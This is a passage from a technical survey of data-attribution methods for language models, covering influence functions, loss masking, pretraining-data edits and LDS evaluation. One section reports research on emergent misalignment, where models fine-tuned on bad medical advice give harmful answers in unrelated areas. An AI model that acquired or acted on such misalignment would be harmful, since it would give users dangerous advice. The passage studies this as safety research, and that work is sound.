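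The two approaches are mathematically related. If the sampled weights follow a bell-shaped distribution around the trained ones and each loss is close to linear over that range, then

Cov(ℓₛ, ℓᵣ) ≈ ∇ℓₛᵀ (H + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓᵣ

This is the influence formula, apart from its sign, with the strength of the pull γ acting as the damping. Real neural networks don't meet these conditions exactly, and the covariance also includes curvature effects that the formula omits. The two groups also examined different parts of the network. Kreer and colleagues varied only the attention weights in their word examples, whereas Grosse and colleagues used only the MLPs.

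The published word pairs, such as "She" and "elle", come from correlations instead of covariances. A correlation measures how consistently two losses move together but not how far. A token whose loss barely changes could therefore have a correlation close to 1 with a query token but have almost no influence on it.

TAME, DABGO and the Bayesian method all score a training token by its own log-probability or loss, so they measure its role as a prediction target but not as context for other tokens.

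### Influence at different points in training

The Bayesian method works on any saved version of a model, including unfinished ones. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) used it to track how tokens' influence on one another changed during the training of the Pythia language models. Very early on, opening delimiters such as left brackets helped the models predict closing ones, and vice versa. Soon, as the models learned to tell them apart, each kind made the other harder to predict. Tokens that continue a pattern from earlier in the text began to influence one another more strongly after about 128 training steps, and this influence grew for roughly 30,000 steps before declining.

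Lee and colleagues checked the idea by retraining a small network that learns facts about animals and plants. At first, learning about dogs helped the network learn about sparrows, since both are animals, but it later interfered when the network had to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog example showed a similar pattern. Removing an example only while its estimated influence was highest did more damage than removing it at other times.

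A score computed from the finished weights can therefore have the wrong sign for an earlier stage of training. Comparing only the first and last versions could also give a total score near zero to a token whose probability rose and then fell back. This probably matters less for a short fine-tuning run like the one in TAME than for pretraining, where a model has much more time to pass through different stages.

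## Masking selected tokens' loss and retraining

If high-scoring tokens taught a model some behavior, a new model trained without their loss terms should show less of it. Masud and Parvez ran this test on the bad medical advice they had scored with TAME. Rathi and Radford used loss masking on a larger scale to keep models from learning medicine during pretraining. Both teams changed the training and measured the result, which gives more direct evidence about causes than any score computed from finished weights.

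### The weighted loss

Loss masking gives each answer token yᵢ a weight wᵢ of 1 or 0. Training then minimizes

L = − Σᵢ wᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) / Σᵢ wᵢ

where x is the question. Suppose an answer reads "It's perfectly safe to skip a dose". If "perfectly" has a weight of 0, the model gets no training signal for producing that word, but still reads it when it predicts "safe".

Dividing by the sum of the weights strengthens the training signal from the tokens that aren't masked. If we mask 40 tokens of a 100-token answer, each remaining token counts for 1/60 of the loss instead of 1/100, so its signal is two thirds stronger. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) avoids this by dividing by the number of all target tokens, masked or not. Masud and Parvez compare masks of equal size, so the stronger signal can't explain a difference between their masks,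 but it slightly complicates the comparison with unmasked training.

### Masking the words of bad medical advice

Masud and Parvez tested what causes emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on flawed data from one field also gives harmful answers in others. They fine-tuned two small "student" models, a 1-billion-parameter Llama and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, on 6,849 of the bad medical answers. The token scores came from larger models of the same two families.

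They trained three versions of each student on the same text with the same settings. One had no mask, one had the top-scoring 40% of answer tokens masked, and one had a random 40% masked. Each version then answered eight questions unrelated to medicine, 100 times each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

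| Training | Llama, misaligned answers | Llama, coherence | Qwen, misaligned answers | Qwen, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.0% | 87.9 | 0.0% | 89.4 |
| Full | 8.6% | 73.8 | 4.5% | 71.3 |
| Random 40% masked | 8.0% | 75.2 | 6.4% | 71.9 |
| Top 40% masked | 0.4% | 87.4 | 0.1% | 91.6 |

Masking the top-scoring tokens cut the number of misaligned answers from 69 to 3 out of 800 in Llama, and from 36 to 1 in Qwen. The rates are imprecise because there were only eight questions. The 95% interval for the fully trained Llama student runs from 3.0% to 14.9%, but its lower end is well above the masked student's upper limit of 1.1%.

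These intervals don't cover the randomness of training, because each figure comes from a single run. The random mask raised Qwen's rate from 4.5% to 6.4%, which is probably noise and suggests that the rates can easily vary by a couple of points. The drop to 0.1% is larger than that, but estimating its size precisely would take more runs.

Masud and Parvez also checked whether the masked students had simply failed to learn from the advice. They measured perplexity on 200 bad answers that they had kept out of training. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal, so a perplexity of 4 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. These are the results for Llama:

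| Type of word | Full training | Random 40% masked | Top 40% masked | Top mask relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance and generality | 7.1 | 8.0 | 29.4 | 3.7 times |
| Other | 10.6 | 11.9 | 25.1 | 2.1 times |
| Function words | 3.3 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 1.4 times |
| Medical | 3.9 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 1.3 times |

Words such as "perfectly" and "safe" accounted for most of the effect. The pattern was similar but weaker in Qwen, with ratios of 4.0 for assurance and generality words and 1.6 for medical words. Masud and Parvez suggest that emergent misalignment may depend more on how confidently the advice is stated than on its medical vocabulary, though they offer this as an interpretation, not a demonstrated mechanism.

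The perplexities are weak evidence for it. As Masud and Parvez acknowledge, a student will be worse at predicting words it wasn't trained to predict. The low perplexity for medical words could mean that the student learned the medical claims, or that those words were easy to predict from the start. The untrained student's perplexities would help distinguish the two, but the paper doesn't give them. A false claim can also consist of ordinary words. In "It's fine to skip a dose", the bad advice depends as much on "fine" and "skip" as on "dose".

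### Other explanations for the drop

The two masks cover the same number of tokens, but the top mask removes much more of the training signal than masking a random 40%, because high-scoring tokens tend to have high surprisal. The Llama student trained with the top mask had an overall perplexity of 12.5 on the bad answers, compared with 6.3 after full training. A student that learned less from bad advice would probably be less misaligned, whichever words were responsible. The Llama student's coherence was also almost back to its level before fine-tuning, as we'd expect if fine-tuning had changed the model very little.

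Training less can have a similar effect. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), an evaluation of 12 open models, stopping fine-tuning early avoided emergent misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. For commercial models whose intermediate versions aren't available, lowering the learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment. Masud and Parvez's random mask only partly rules out reduced training as the explanation for their result, because it leaves most of the high-loss tokens in place.

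Masks based on surprisal alone can also far outperform random ones at preventing memorization. For *Surprise Masking*, a team at OpenAI fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model on code containing 100 invented private values, such as account IDs, each appearing in 100 training examples. Another model, which had never seen these values, measured the average surprisal of each run of four tokens, and the team masked the loss on the most surprising runs. The team then gave the fine-tuned model roughly the first three quarters of each value and let it try 128 times to complete the rest. The model approximately completed 66% of the values after ordinary training, 2% after the strongest surprisal mask, and between 66% and 80% after random masks of matching sizes.

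The result also held for habits of style, which are closer to the tone of medical advice. Some of the training code came from ten simulated users with quirks such as unnecessary parentheses. The model reproduced a user's quirk on 24% of tasks after ordinary training, 8.5% with a random mask and 1.3% with a surprisal mask of the same size. The surprisal mask did nearly as well as masking exactly the quirky tokens, which gave 1%.

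The OpenAI team also tested surprisal on medical advice from the group that created Masud and Parvez's data. Surprisal ranked a risky answer above a safer one about 89% of the time. This test compared whole answers and involved no retraining, so it doesn't show which words matter. But a mask based only on surprisal might well have reduced misalignment in the student models too. TAME's scores would be more convincing if masking based on them reduced misalignment more than masking based on surprisal alone.

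Another weakness of random masking as a control is that it leaves about 60% of the occurrences of any common word in the loss, so the model still has many chances to learn the word "perfectly". A mask based on scores probably covers most occurrences of the words it targets. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans et al., 2025) also drops an arbitrary subset of tokens from the loss, but it chooses them based on the preceding text, so a repeated passage is masked in the same places each time. In the OpenAI experiments, this method made the model complete private values less often, but also made it noticeably worse at coding. A stricter control for TAME would randomly choose words with similar surprisal and frequency to the targeted words and mask them throughout the data.

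Masud and Parvez list a surprisal-matched mask and smaller masks as future work. They chose 40% to make the intervention strong and did not tune it. The top 10% of tokens held about half of the total positive score, so masking far fewer might be enough. If masking 5% had nearly the same effect, that would be much stronger evidence that the highest-scoring words matter. The experiment shows that a large group of tokens was necessary for the behavior in two small models trained on one kind of bad advice. It can't separate the effects of "perfectly" and "safe" from each other, or from those of the thousands of other words masked with them.

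### Keeping medicine out of pretraining

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on educational web pages. They wanted the models to learn as little medicine as possible while still learning related subjects such as biology. Medicine stood in for dangerous knowledge because models of this size are too weak to show dangerous abilities.

To decide which tokens were medical, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. They labeled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features of Google's Gemma 2 model. They then extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered a phrase like "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter". Running this procedure on the whole training text would have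 taken too much compute, so they used its labels to train a small classifier that reads the text on both sides of each token.

Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical words. A document-level classifier marked 18% of the documents as medical, but token-level labels showed that only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Removing whole documents therefore discards a lot of nonmedical text and still leaves medical passages elsewhere. To compare token filtering with document filtering, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters on text with 3% to 50% of the tokens filtered out. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering harmed the models' predictions of biology text less than document filtering did.

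They measured the effect at larger scales as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss

For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. The 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering.

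The exact figure of 7,000 is somewhat uncertain because it probably relies on extrapolating to unfiltered models smaller than any Rathi and Radford trained. They trained each model on an amount of text suited to its size, so compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, and their smallest model would have used about 1/900 of the compute of their largest. This uncertainty is far too small to explain the difference between token removal and document filtering.

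Loss on medical text is also an imperfect measure of medical ability, particularly when masking acts directly on that loss. Rathi and Radford therefore trained the largest models further to answer questions and tested them on medical exams. Models trained with either kind of filtering scored close to chance on both the Indian and the US exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but did not affect scores in other sciences or the humanities.

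The models also answered common health questions in their own words, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. Token filtering made correct answers 10 to 20 times rarer than in the unfiltered model, depending on which of the paper's summaries is used. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model gave contaminated food as the cause, while the model trained with loss masking gave "bullying, peer pressure, and social media".

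In experiments with models of up to 521 million parameters, loss masking was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training than when it started at the beginning. Randomly flipping even a small share of the labels also made filtering noticeably weaker.

This is strong evidence for filtering individual tokens, but it doesn't validate influence scores or TAME. Rathi and Radford's classifier labels tokens by whether they are about medicine, not by how much they improve the model's medical ability. A news article about drug prices may contain many medical words that teach a model almost nothing about treating patients, while a chemistry lesson with no medical words may help it learn how a drug works. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier makes both kinds of error, and suggest filtering by attribution scores as a possible next step. Testing this would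 require comparing attribution scores with topic labels on the same corpus, with the same number of tokens masked.

### Loss masking compared with token removal

Rathi and Radford tried both loss masking and token removal, which also hides the medical words from the model as context. To compare how durable the two methods' effects were, they trained each filtered model further on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. For reference, they also tested RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of medical text.

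| Method, at 1.8 billion parameters | Medical text needed to undo it, compared with RMU |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.5 times as much |
| Loss masking | 3 times as much |
| Token removal | 13 times as much |

Undoing token removal took about four times as much text as undoing loss masking. This suggests that the model trained with loss masking had already learned something useful about medical words by reading them. After token removal, further training also has to teach the model to process words it has rarely or never read, which may explain part of the difference.

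Rathi and Radford also trained the models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary ones. The model with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford suspect that filtered models learn to refuse by distinguishing words they were trained on from words they weren't. That would fit the difference between the two methods, because medical words are much less familiar to a model that never received them as input.

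### What a masked word can still teach

Training can still change how the model processes a word whose loss is masked. If we mask the loss on "stroke" in "After her stroke she could no longer move her left arm," the model still has to predict "no longer move", and it can do that better if it represents a stroke as something that can cause paralysis. The losses on those later words send updates back through the position of "stroke". Rathi and Radford would presumably have masked some of the later words too, but their classifier misses some medical text, and ordinary words around a masked term can also carry a lot of information about it.

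Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, use this effect deliberately. In one experiment they fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on statements about invented authors, such as "Roshni Rahman is best known for her work in the genre of Chick Lit." They masked the loss on the names and nothing else. Then they asked the model questions that included the names:

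| Training | Answers that contain an author's name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |

The model trained with masked names rarely produced them, whereas the untrained model often did because it copied them from the questions. The masked-name model still gave about three quarters as many fully correct answers as the model with ordinary training, as we'd expect from the earlier results on word order. The name came first in the statement and served as context for the facts, which still counted toward the loss, so the model could go from the name to the facts when a question supplied the name.

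In *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, Kosireddy and Lucas (2025) found masking highly effective at keeping models from memorizing sensitive information, where the aim is to stop the model from producing the masked words. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' result, because answering a question about a named author only requires the model to recognize the name, not produce it.

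After masking, a model can still learn part of a skill from the rest of its training data. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, studied this in chess, where they could define a skill precisely. They trained models on written game records and masked the loss on every move made in reply to a check. A model with 64 million parameters then put about half of its probability on illegal moves that would have been legal if the king were not in check, compared with 2% for a model trained on every move. But among the legal replies, its top choice was the move actually played in 64% of positions, against 68% for the model trained on every move and 30% for chance.

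The masked model still had the replies to check in its context, so it might have learned from them that way. To rule this out, Marosi and Antal trained other models only on games in which no check ever occurred. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the played move first among the legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for fully trained models. Fully trained models therefore got most of their ability to choose a good reply from ordinary moves, although they learned to respect the check largely from replies to check.

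They also kept only a fraction f of the loss terms for replies to check, and compared models that predicted the other moves equally well. The odds that a model gives a legal reply, rather than one that leaves the king in check, were close to

odds(f) = f · odds(1) + (1 − f) · odds(0)

Here odds(1) comes from a model that kept all the loss terms and odds(0) from one that kept none. Suppose these are 20 to 1 and 1 to 1. Keeping a tenth of the terms then gives odds of 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9, or a probability of 74%, which is about halfway between the 50% with no terms and the 95% with all of them. Keeping even a small share of the terms can thus preserve much of a skill, which is a reason to mask every relevant token in a causal test.

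The formula worked well for chess and reasonably well for country capitals in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on web text. For several other skills, it was accurate only after the researchers fitted extra parameters. Masking random moves at the same density did not change when the chess models learned to handle check, so the delay came from removing those particular loss terms.

Once Marosi and Antal restored the masked loss terms, the most advanced chess models learned the skill with less than 1% of the data that a new model needed, or 3% to 8% counting some preparatory training steps. The same models took 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn a scrambled version of the rule, although the two versions were equally hard for new models, so the earlier training had prepared them for this skill specifically. Such preparation may also explain why larger filtered models needed a smaller share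 of their pretraining budget to relearn medicine in Rathi and Radford's experiments.

Loss masking can therefore have little effect on an answer even when the masked tokens would have been enough to teach it, because other text supplies the same knowledge. It can also have little effect because the tokens mattered as context. Yuan and colleagues demonstrated this by replacing some words in training text with plausible but wrong ones. Masking the loss on exactly those words undid none of the damage, but adding a signal to the input that marked them as unreliable undid about 40% of it.

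A token can become a useful instruction even when its loss is masked. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), models read an invented token throughout part of their training text, but its loss was set to zero, so they learned to respond to the token without learning to write it. After later fine-tuning on risky advice, a model trained this way behaved much more safely than one that had also learned to predict the token. The researchers don't yet know why. Because masking a token's loss leaves the token in the text, an experiment has to change the text the model reads to measure what the token contributes as context.

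## Editing words in pretraining documents and rerunning training

To measure what a phrase contributes in both of its roles, a researcher can remove it from the pretraining text and retrain the model. Training from scratch is rarely affordable, but the developers of some open models publish checkpoints, which are versions saved at many points in training, along with the data in its original order. A researcher can load a checkpoint, edit the documents that came next and rerun only that stretch. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) turned this into a general procedure and tried it on factual knowledge.

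### Rerunning part of pretraining

Take the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose facts the model has just learned. Suppose that at step 2,000 it ranks "Paris" first among the candidate answers to "The capital city of France is", which it did not do at step 1,500, and that it gets this right at every later checkpoint tested.
2. Search the documents from steps 1,500 to 2,000 for those that may have taught the fact, such as all documents that mention both "France" and "Paris".
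3. Edit these documents so that the two names no longer appear together. This can mean changing a few words or replacing the whole document.
4. Load the checkpoint from step 1,500 and train it up to step 2,000 again, with the edited documents in place and everything else in the original order.
5. Compare the new model's answers with those of a model trained on the unedited text.

The restart also needs the optimizer state, which includes running averages of past gradients that help determine each update. Without it, the rerun would differ from the original run even if no text were edited.

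Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they repeated exactly the same stretch of training. They attribute this to spreading the work over many GPUs. They therefore ran every condition three or five times and compared the averages.

Both case studies replace whole documents rather than single words. Over 96% of the replacements had the same number of tokens as the originals, so the surrounding text stayed in position.

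### Removing and adding pairs of names

The first case study used simple facts that link two names, such as "iOS is a product of Apple Inc.", from a dataset called ParaRel. The team studied OLMo 2 1B and 7B, two open models with roughly 1 and 7 billion parameters. They reran 500 steps of training for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one, at two points each within the first 3,150 steps, because the models learn most of these facts early.

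| Edit | Share of documents replaced | Accuracy on the chosen facts |
|---|---|---|
| Remove documents that mention both names | 0.5% to 4.7% | Fell, but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the baseline |
| Remove documents that mention either name | 17.3% to 43.7% | Fell so far that no learning remained |
| Add documents that mention both names | 1.3% to 9.9% | Rose well above the baseline, but not to 100% |

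The baseline is the accuracy from always choosing the most common answer for that type of fact. If the model had learned these facts only from documents with both names, removing those documents should have brought accuracy down to this level.

Removing every document with either name did suppress the learning completely, but the reason is unclear. Documents that mention only France may help a model learn about its capital, or a model that has read nothing about France for hundreds of steps may be worse at questions about France. General damage to the model is a less likely explanation, because accuracy on the other facts hardly changed.

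The team also tried replacing the documents with others that express the same type of relation between different names. For Paris and France, these might be documents about the capital of Peru. The effect was similar to using unrelated replacements, so training on similar statements did not make up for the missing pair of names.

### Multiple-choice questions

Many questions can't be reduced to two names, such as which of plants, mushrooms, bacteria and robots doesn't eliminate waste. For these, Nadkarni and colleagues searched for documents with BM25, which matches words, and DPR, which compares text embeddings. They searched with each question and its correct answer, and took the 1,000 best matches per question. They replaced between 3.5% and 21.3% of the documents this way.

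They removed documents for questions the model had just learned, and added documents for questions it had originally learned only in the next stretch. These are the average accuracies, in percent:

| Model and benchmark | Just learned, unedited text | BM25 matches removed | DPR matches removed | Learned later, unedited text | BM25 matches added | DPR matches added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8 | 76.0 | 86.0 | 21.3 | 29.1 | 22.0 |
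| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 | 15.2 | 22.7 | 13.6 |
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 | 20.4 | 47.1 | 34.3 |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 | 13.6 | 53.7 | 31.9 |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 | 14.9 | 34.5 | 25.3 |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 | 11.9 | 59.4 | 49.6 |

The baseline is 25% to 28%. Every removal lowered accuracy, and removing the BM25 matches always lowered it more, but accuracy stayed well above the baseline.

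The columns for unedited text show how much noise there is. The team chose "just learned" questions that the original model answered correctly, yet reruns on the same text got only 78% to 90% of them right. The "learned later" questions are biased the other way, because the team chose ones the model was still getting wrong. Their accuracy starts below the baseline, so any disturbance that reshuffled the answers would tend to raise it. This could partly explain the rise from 15.2% to 22.7% on OpenBookQA, but the rises to between 47% and 59% are too large to be explained this way.

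Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that existing ways of finding relevant documents do not fully account for a model's correct answers. One reason is that the searches are imprecise. Across both case studies, GPT-5 judged that between 10% and 61% of sampled matches contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the dataset and search method. The searches presumably also miss useful documents, although doubling the number of matches per question changed little in early tests. A model might also combine information from several documents, none of which states the fact.

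Another possibility is that much of the learning happened earlier. Each rerun starts from a checkpoint that has already trained on at least 1,000 steps of unedited text. A model that has nearly learned a fact by then may need little more training to finish learning it, and removing documents from one later stretch can't undo what it already learned. The team did not edit the data from the start of pretraining because of the cost.

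### Pronoun swaps and mass deletion

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) had earlier edited single words in the same way. They took checkpoints of four models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, from before the last 21 billion tokens of pretraining (about 7% of the total). They replaced the masculine pronouns in the remaining text with feminine ones and finished training the models on it. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also did this over the last 21% of pretraining.

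WinoBias measures whether a model matches pronouns to occupations according to stereotype. All the retrained models did so less often, and the largest switched to favoring the less stereotyped pronoun. Bias also fell on a second, noisier benchmark, while performance on a general language test changed only slightly.

Each swap changes a word in both of its roles, but it also adds new evidence. The largest model probably changed direction because it was trained on billions of tokens in which women did almost everything, which is more evidence than the absence of "he" would have provided.

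In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) made a much larger edit and retrained from scratch. They sampled trivia questions such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" and deleted every document that mentioned both the question's subject and its answer, here Dante and Florence. This removed about 30% of C4, a large collection of web pages. They then compared a 4.8-billion-parameter model trained on the remaining text with one trained on all of C4.

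Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many matching documents. It hardly changed on questions with few, because the original model rarely answered those correctly.

The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps. Kandpal and colleagues tried to account for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but a shorter run would lower accuracy on those questions too. Comparing them with similar questions whose documents remained would separate the effect of deletion from that of shorter training. The deletion was also imprecise, since only 33% of a sample of 300 matched documents contained enough information to answer the question.

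*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) estimated the effect of co-occurrence from existing data and models, without retraining, and also found that it influences factual predictions. This takes much less compute than retraining, but the estimate depends on accounting for everything else that makes some facts easier than others.

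### Invented facts

With real facts, researchers have to guess which documents taught the model. Invented facts, like those that Yu and colleagues used, remove the guesswork.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed pretraining OLMo models from checkpoints and inserted passages about fictional subjects, such as a government of Mars, into the training data. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or paraphrased. They then tracked the log-probability of short phrases that completed statements about these subjects.

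Each exposure quickly raised the log-probability, which then declined. The decline was roughly linear in the logarithm of the number of steps, so the model lost about as much of the gain between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Exact copies produced a larger rise than paraphrases, but their gain faded faster, and the two ended at a similar level. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model can't learn a fact, however long it trains, if the gain from each exposure fades before the next one.

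In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) studied how often a model needs to read a fact to learn it. Every 1,000 steps, an algorithm measured the probability the model assigned to a set of invented facts and adjusted how often they appeared in the training text that followed. After training on 210 billion tokens, the 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly answered 25% of questions about these facts. To save compute, the researchers ran this experiment and nine others in a single training run, and in their tests they found negligible interference between the experiments.

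Even when the facts are invented, a model can score better without having learned them. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *A Fictional Q&A Dataset for Studying Memorization and Knowledge Acquisition*, fine-tuned models on documents about fictional events. News articles, blog posts and other varied documents improved the models' answers more than structured lists of the same facts did. However, some results suggested that the models relied on general patterns in the fictional text rather than on the individual facts. Testing the model on other invented events that it has never read about is one way to check for this.

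### How much text to change

Nadkarni and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing an edit. If only a few words change, any effect must come from those words, but it may be too small to measure. Replacing many documents is more likely to change the model's answers, but it also changes how often other words appear and which topics the training data covers. For example, removing every document that mentions both France and Paris would also remove much of the text about museums, fashion and the French Revolution.

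The size of an edit depends on how much of each document changes and how many documents it covers. The pronoun swap changed little in any one sentence but covered billions of tokens, which is probably why it had a clear effect.

The same approach might work for facts. In documents that mention "France", a researcher could replace every "Paris" with a placeholder and leave the rest of the text alone. In another run, the researcher could remove only "France". Comparing documents that mention France first with those that mention Paris first would test whether the Astrobia result holds in real pretraining. The influence scores predict that removing the question words (here, "France") matters mainly when they come before the answer ("Paris"). Replacing whole documents can't test this because it removes both names at once.

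### When an edit has no visible effect

If an edit doesn't change the model's answer, other documents may have taught the model the same thing. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, measured how common this is for memorized text. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token sequences whose second half a model could reproduce word for word from the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the training text and trained new models from scratch.

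The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. The team searched for the sources of a few of these and found near-duplicates every time. When they deleted every passage that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a sequence, the models completed about 1% of the sequences, and a larger share of those were predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. In their shared training run, Bordt and Pawelczyk also found that a model completed 74% of the sequences they tested, although none had appeared verbatim in its training data.

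Near-duplicates are a problem for masking single words too. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on many copies of a text, replacing about half the tokens in each copy with random ones, at different positions each time. Even a model with half a billion parameters could then reproduce the original text word for word. Masking a word in one document will therefore have little effect if the model also trains on a copy that still contains it.

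Accuracy can also miss a change, for example if the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.8 to 0.5 but "Paris" is still the most likely answer.

Later training can also erase an effect. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 small GPT-2 models, with eight random seeds in each of four conditions. In three conditions, they inserted a passage of 194 tokens into one batch at step 200 of 9,536, using a different passage in each. Models with the same seed were identical up to that point, and the training was fully reproducible. Two of the passages were ordinary prose, one about a real person and one about an invented person. Fifty steps later, models trained on one of these two passages predicted it better than models trained on the other, with average surprisal about 0.04 lower per token. This held for both passages and all eight seeds. By the end of training, the researchers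 could no longer detect a difference.

There may still have been a final effect. For the passage about the invented person, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a final difference of 0.025. The early difference was 0.039, so the experiment would probably have detected it if it had lasted. For the passage about the real person, a difference had to be 0.079 to have the same chance of detection. The early difference was only 0.044, so the experiment could easily have missed it even if none of it had faded.

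Even when training is reproducible, two runs drift apart once a single batch differs, so the noise remains. By the end of training, the distance between the weights of edited models and their unedited twins was 44% of the distance between models with different seeds. A passage of random keyboard characters moved the weights about as far as the prose did. One group of edited models even differed detectably from their twins in predicting a passage they had never been trained on. Speck and Shepard therefore compared models trained on different passages at the same point, rather than edited models with unedited ones. Nadkarni and colleagues could add a similar control by replacing the same number of randomly chosen documents and measuring how far accuracy falls on the same questions.

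## How well attribution scores predict the effect of removing data

If an attribution score is accurate, retraining the model without the scored text should change its answer by about the predicted amount. Since testing passages one at a time is impractical, researchers remove many together, retrain, and compare the results with the scores. One method predicts these results almost perfectly in small fine-tuning experiments, but the methods people use on large models do much worse.

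### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers usually evaluate attribution scores with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They draw random subsets of the training data, train a model on each, and measure the query's log-probability. They also predict each result by adding up the attribution scores of the passages in the subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between predictions and results, averaged over many queries. It is 1 if the two rankings match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

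Suppose there are four training passages, with scores of 5 for A, 3 for B, 1 for C and −1 for D. Here are invented results for five subsets:

| Passages kept | Predicted total | Log-probability after retraining | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 8 | −1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 6 | −1.6 | 2 | 3 |
| B, C | 4 | −1.4 | 3 | 2 |
| B, D | 2 | −2.2 | 4 | 4 |
| C, D | 0 | −2.5 | 5 | 5 |

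The two orders differ only in the second and third places. If d is the difference between a subset's two ranks and n is the number of subsets,

LDS = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9

Multiplying every score by 1,000 wouldn't change the linear datamodeling score (LDS), so a high LDS doesn't mean that the scores predict the size of the effect. The prediction also assumes that the effects of removing different pieces of training data add up, which they don't if two pieces state the same fact.

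Randomness in training limits the LDS too. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected squared error of a prediction f̂ into two parts:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f)

Here f is the result of retraining on a given subset. This result varies with the order of the data and the starting weights. A better attribution method can reduce the first term but not the second. Researchers can shrink the second term by averaging several training runs per subset, or eliminate it by fixing the data order and starting weights.

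### A local substitute for retraining

Influence functions with damping don't directly estimate the result of retraining. They estimate the proximal Bregman response function, which starts from the finished weights θₛ and finds new weights θ that minimize

(1/N) Σᵢ D(θ, θₛ; zᵢ) + εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²

D is a Bregman divergence, which in a language model measures how far the predictions on passage zᵢ have moved from those of the finished model. The middle term changes how much the passage under study counts, and setting ε = −1/N removes it. The last term, the "proximal" one, keeps the model's weights close to where they were. The influence formula with G + λI gives the rate at which the minimizing weights change as ε moves away from zero.

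Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC against this response function and found it about as accurate as older estimators that take far longer to compute. But an accurate estimate of the local response can still predict the result of retraining poorly. Suppose one passage is the only source of a fact, and the finished model gives the fact a probability of 0.99. The passage's gradient is almost zero, so removing its loss term barely moves the weights, and the probability might fall to 0.98. A score close to zero would correctly reflect that small change, but a model retrained without the passage would never learn the fact and might give it a probability of 0.01.

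The predicted and actual effects can also differ because retraining starts from the beginning and may end at very different weights. LDS tests also often remove a large share of the data, while the influence formula describes a very small change. Ilyas and Engstrom note that for neural networks, the usual approximations to influence functions are not guaranteed to be correct and may not even measure the same thing.

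### Differentiating through the training run

MAGIC avoids the local approximation by differentiating through training itself. It gives each training example i a weight wᵢ on its loss, normally 1, and calculates how the query result f would change with each weight. The prediction for a different set of weights is

f̂(w) = f(1) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂wᵢ)(wᵢ − 1)

where f(1) is the result with every weight at 1. Setting wᵢ to 0 removes example i.

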